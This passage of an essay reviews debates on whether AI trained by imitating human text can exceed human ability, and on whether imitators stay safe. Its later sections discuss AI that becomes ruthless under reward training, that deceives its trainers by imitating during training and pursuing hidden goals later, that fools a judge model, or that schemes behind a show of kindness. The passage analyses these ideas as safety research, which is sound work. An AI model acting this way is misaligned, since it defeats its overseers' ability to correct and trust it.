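Victor Levoso objected that Byrnes is describing a failure to imitate. If people in the box would invent new fields and the models wouldn't, the models are poor copies of people. A better copy would also reproduce the way people learn.

Byrnes answers with the example of a system that watches another network learn an Atari game over a million rounds of updates. Once the watcher is trained, its parameters are fixed. It may play as well as the other network did at some stage, but to copy the learning itself, it would have to reproduce the effect of a million updates without changing any parameters. He accepts that Solomonoff induction could do this, because it covers every program, including the other network's learning algorithm, but real imitators are limited to what their own design can compute. Searching for the right learning algorithm also takes a lot of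 computation. Byrnes notes that even ambitious searches are over options that take about 100 bits to specify, far fewer than the code of a typical learning algorithm contains.

One commenter replied that the number of layers limits only a single pass through the network. Each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so later passes can build on a good explanation. Reward training could teach the model to write explanations that suit it. Byrnes responded that the textbooks already contain good explanations and that the model's notes would be more text of the same kind. The commenter still thought such notes were possible, though perhaps very inefficient.

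Another commenter attributed the limit to the transformer. In one pass, a transformer with *D* layers can perform at most on the order of *D* steps of gradient descent, while a network with a memory it updates as it reads could perform many more. This seems right, and Byrnes's concession about Solomonoff induction supports it. Byrnes's argument is stronger against today's models with fixed parameters than against imitation in general.

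A commenter cited an experiment on whether a network can learn to learn by imitation. The network copied another agent's entire learning history and then improved quickly on its own. Byrnes compared this to watching a friend work out how to beat an opponent in a video game. The viewer may then win on the second try, but only by using the friend's strategy. He said a better test would be to cut off the recording while the teacher is still improving and see whether the copier gets past that point. The commenter conceded that the experiment's graph did not show this. The commenter also described a later system, OmniRL, which learned from automatically generated tasks and adapted to completely new ones, but did not beat good agents trained by reward on those tasks.

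AI developers disagree about how hard it will be to make models that keep learning. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sees the lack of this ability as a major bottleneck, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the problem may be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. If the solution is to keep updating the model's parameters, Byrnes would not count the result as imitation. Someone would still have to choose what the model learns from, and would need a way to tell good ideas from bad ones.

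### Why prediction can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky challenges the idea of a human ceiling in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He points out that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Someone can choose the primes 101 and 103, multiply them and write "10,403, 101, 103". To predict the second number, a reader has to factorise the first. Finzi and colleagues illustrate the same asymmetry with the murder mystery.

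Yudkowsky gives several other examples. The results section of a scientific paper reports experimental outcomes that the scientists may not have been able to foresee. An author can spend days on a passage that the model has to predict token by token in a fixed number of steps. A perfect predictor also has to predict which mistakes people will make, which takes more understanding than making them.

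The training objective therefore still favours improvement after a model reaches human level. Reviewers of the essay mostly accepted this but disputed what follows from it. One pointed out that the same is true of nearly all tasks, including chess and calculating the digits of π. Another accepted the conclusion but considered a step in the reasoning invalid, because the difficulty of doing a task perfectly doesn't show how well a limited system will do it. For example, predicting the passwords from their hashes in the previous section would lower a model's error, but no realistic amount of training would teach a model to do it if the hash is secure.

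A predictor's output may not reveal abilities that exceed those of its sources. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who can foresee a person's errors and repeats them when she plays that person. To draw out the extra knowledge, a user has to ask for something that depends on the world rather than on the writer's skill, such as the results of a new experiment that the user describes. A correct prediction would go beyond what the experimenters knew. The model could have learned to make it from published measurements, without copying anyone who could make the same prediction.

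DragonGod, another LessWrong writer, goes further and treats AI systems as products of selection. Selecting for good play at noughts and crosses produces a weak, narrow system, while selecting for good play at Go produces a much stronger one. DragonGod thinks that selecting for accurate prediction of humanity's writing would, with enough pressure, produce general intelligence far above the human level. When tailcalled asked how, DragonGod said the full argument wasn't written up yet. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that human brains also learn by predicting what they will sense next. If so, training by prediction doesn't in itself imply a low limit on ability.

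DragonGod's argument works best for abilities that help a model predict a lot of text, such as following a line of reasoning or doing arithmetic. It is weaker for rare expertise, which, like the missing proof step, hardly affects the model's average error.

### New mathematics in 2026

In March 2026, Byrnes wrote that language models had not produced useful new concepts in mathematics, despite impressive achievements, and that mathematicians seemed to agree. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

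If these results are correct and new, AI systems can prove things that no human had proved. That makes it hard to argue that human knowledge is a strict limit for these systems, but it doesn't show that imitation alone was enough to exceed it. Leading models learn from human text and then from reward, and we can't tell from the manuscripts which of the two produced the new ideas.

It would help to compare a model before and after its reward training, using the same problems and the same number of attempts. Even if the base model also found new proofs, its success might depend partly on a checker selecting the valid ones. If one attempt in a million is valid, a checker that picks it out supplies about 20 bits. Those bits follow from the axioms, as the results of AlphaZero's games follow from the rules of chess, so the checker would calculate them without adding new facts.

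Byrnes had already made a similar point about an earlier system that used the proof assistant Lean. A commenter took that system as a sign that models could keep improving by learning from their own work. Byrnes replied that the system used Lean to determine which proofs were valid, while people did mathematics for centuries without one.

A new theorem also doesn't always involve a new concept. It can come from combining two known methods that nobody had tried together, like the copier with both halves of the lock's sequence. Byrnes's claim is about inventing whole fields such as linear algebra. To test it, mathematicians would have to judge whether the manuscripts contain ideas that others can build on, which a proof checker can't do.

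### What copying does to an agent's goals

How a system gets its skills may also affect what it tries to do. The *orthogonality thesis* in AI safety holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. tailcalled thinks it applies to consequentialist systems but not to imitators. Human actions are useful to copy because people chose them to serve human values, so a copier acquires some of those values along with the skills.

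Byrnes also thinks that imitators aren't ruthless by default, because most of the people they copy aren't. He thinks methods that search for the highest score do produce ruthless AI by default, so that a rule against lying turns into a rule against getting caught, and the goal of making someone happy can lead to drugging them by force. Since he expects only such methods to go far beyond human knowledge, he expects highly advanced AI to be ruthless unless researchers find a way to prevent it.

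Levoso replied that people are consequentialists too, but their social instincts restrain them. A model that copied both traits might go on learning without becoming ruthless. Levoso still expects developers to produce ruthless systems by accident unless they are very careful or very lucky. Another commenter put the chance that a model's good character survives further learning at more than 50%, arguing that people choose projects according to their values, get better at carrying them out, and often notice when the results conflict with what they care about. The commenter also suggested that developers could keep training a model's character while it learns.

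Byrnes doubts that this would work for long. Training a model to describe itself as honest makes it more honest only because people who describe themselves that way usually are. If everyone who promised honesty then lied, the same training would make the model dishonest. The further a model moves from human text, the less developers can rely on that link. They could use a fixed copy of the original model to judge the new one, but Byrnes expects that strong training would lead the new model to fool the judge.

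Byrnes also doubts that selection by results would favour sincere kindness over scheming. He argues that a clever enough person who cared only about having many grandchildren could copy a kinder person's behaviour whenever that helped. A commenter answered that people who only pretend to care about their friends usually do worse, because others see through them and keeping up the pretence takes effort. The commenter added that developers can inspect an AI system far more closely than people can inspect each other. Byrnes's argument assumes that nobody can read the schemer's mind, so it is weaker if developers can detect the scheming.

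### Are pure imitators safe?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced system trained only to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity go extinct if they had such control. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating humans very poorly, and its training would have pushed it away from such behaviour.

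Cohen and Hutter also respond to six arguments that such a system could be dangerous anyway, most of which involve some part of the imitator pursuing a goal of its own. One is that accurate prediction requires a part that decides what to think about, and that this part might seize outside resources to improve its predictions. They answer that this part's decisions have never visibly affected anything outside the calculation. The simplest model of their effects therefore covers only the calculation, and the part has no reason to consider effects on the outside world.

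Another argument is that an imitator that prefers simplicity might learn to "achieve this goal in the best possible way", because that is a simpler description than "achieve it as a human would". The reply is that the simpler description doesn't fit human behaviour. Even people who work extremely hard on a project don't try to take over the world to make sure it succeeds, and an advanced learner can tell the difference.

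A third argument is about deception. Part of a model might have its own goals, imitate people well during training so that training doesn't change it, and pursue those goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter point out that during training this part would only approve the output of another part that does the imitating. Since a constant signal could do the same job, they expect training to replace the deceptive part or put it to better use. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

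Their case is persuasive for a faithful imitator in familiar situations, but a deployed system may face unfamiliar ones. The model that left the road showed how a small error can take a copier outside its training data, where its behaviour may no longer resemble a person's. A human-like system running as a million copies would also be in a position that no human has been in. And perhaps nobody has taken over the world more because people's power is limited than because they are restrained, as commenters suggested by pointing out that powerful people have often been ruthless.

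The argument also depends on the system staying hard to distinguish from a human. The more a copier's abilities exceed people's, the less we can infer from human behaviour about how it will use them. Cohen and Hutter don't extend their defence to systems trained by reward, some of which they consider dangerous, so it doesn't cover language models trained by reward after learning from text.
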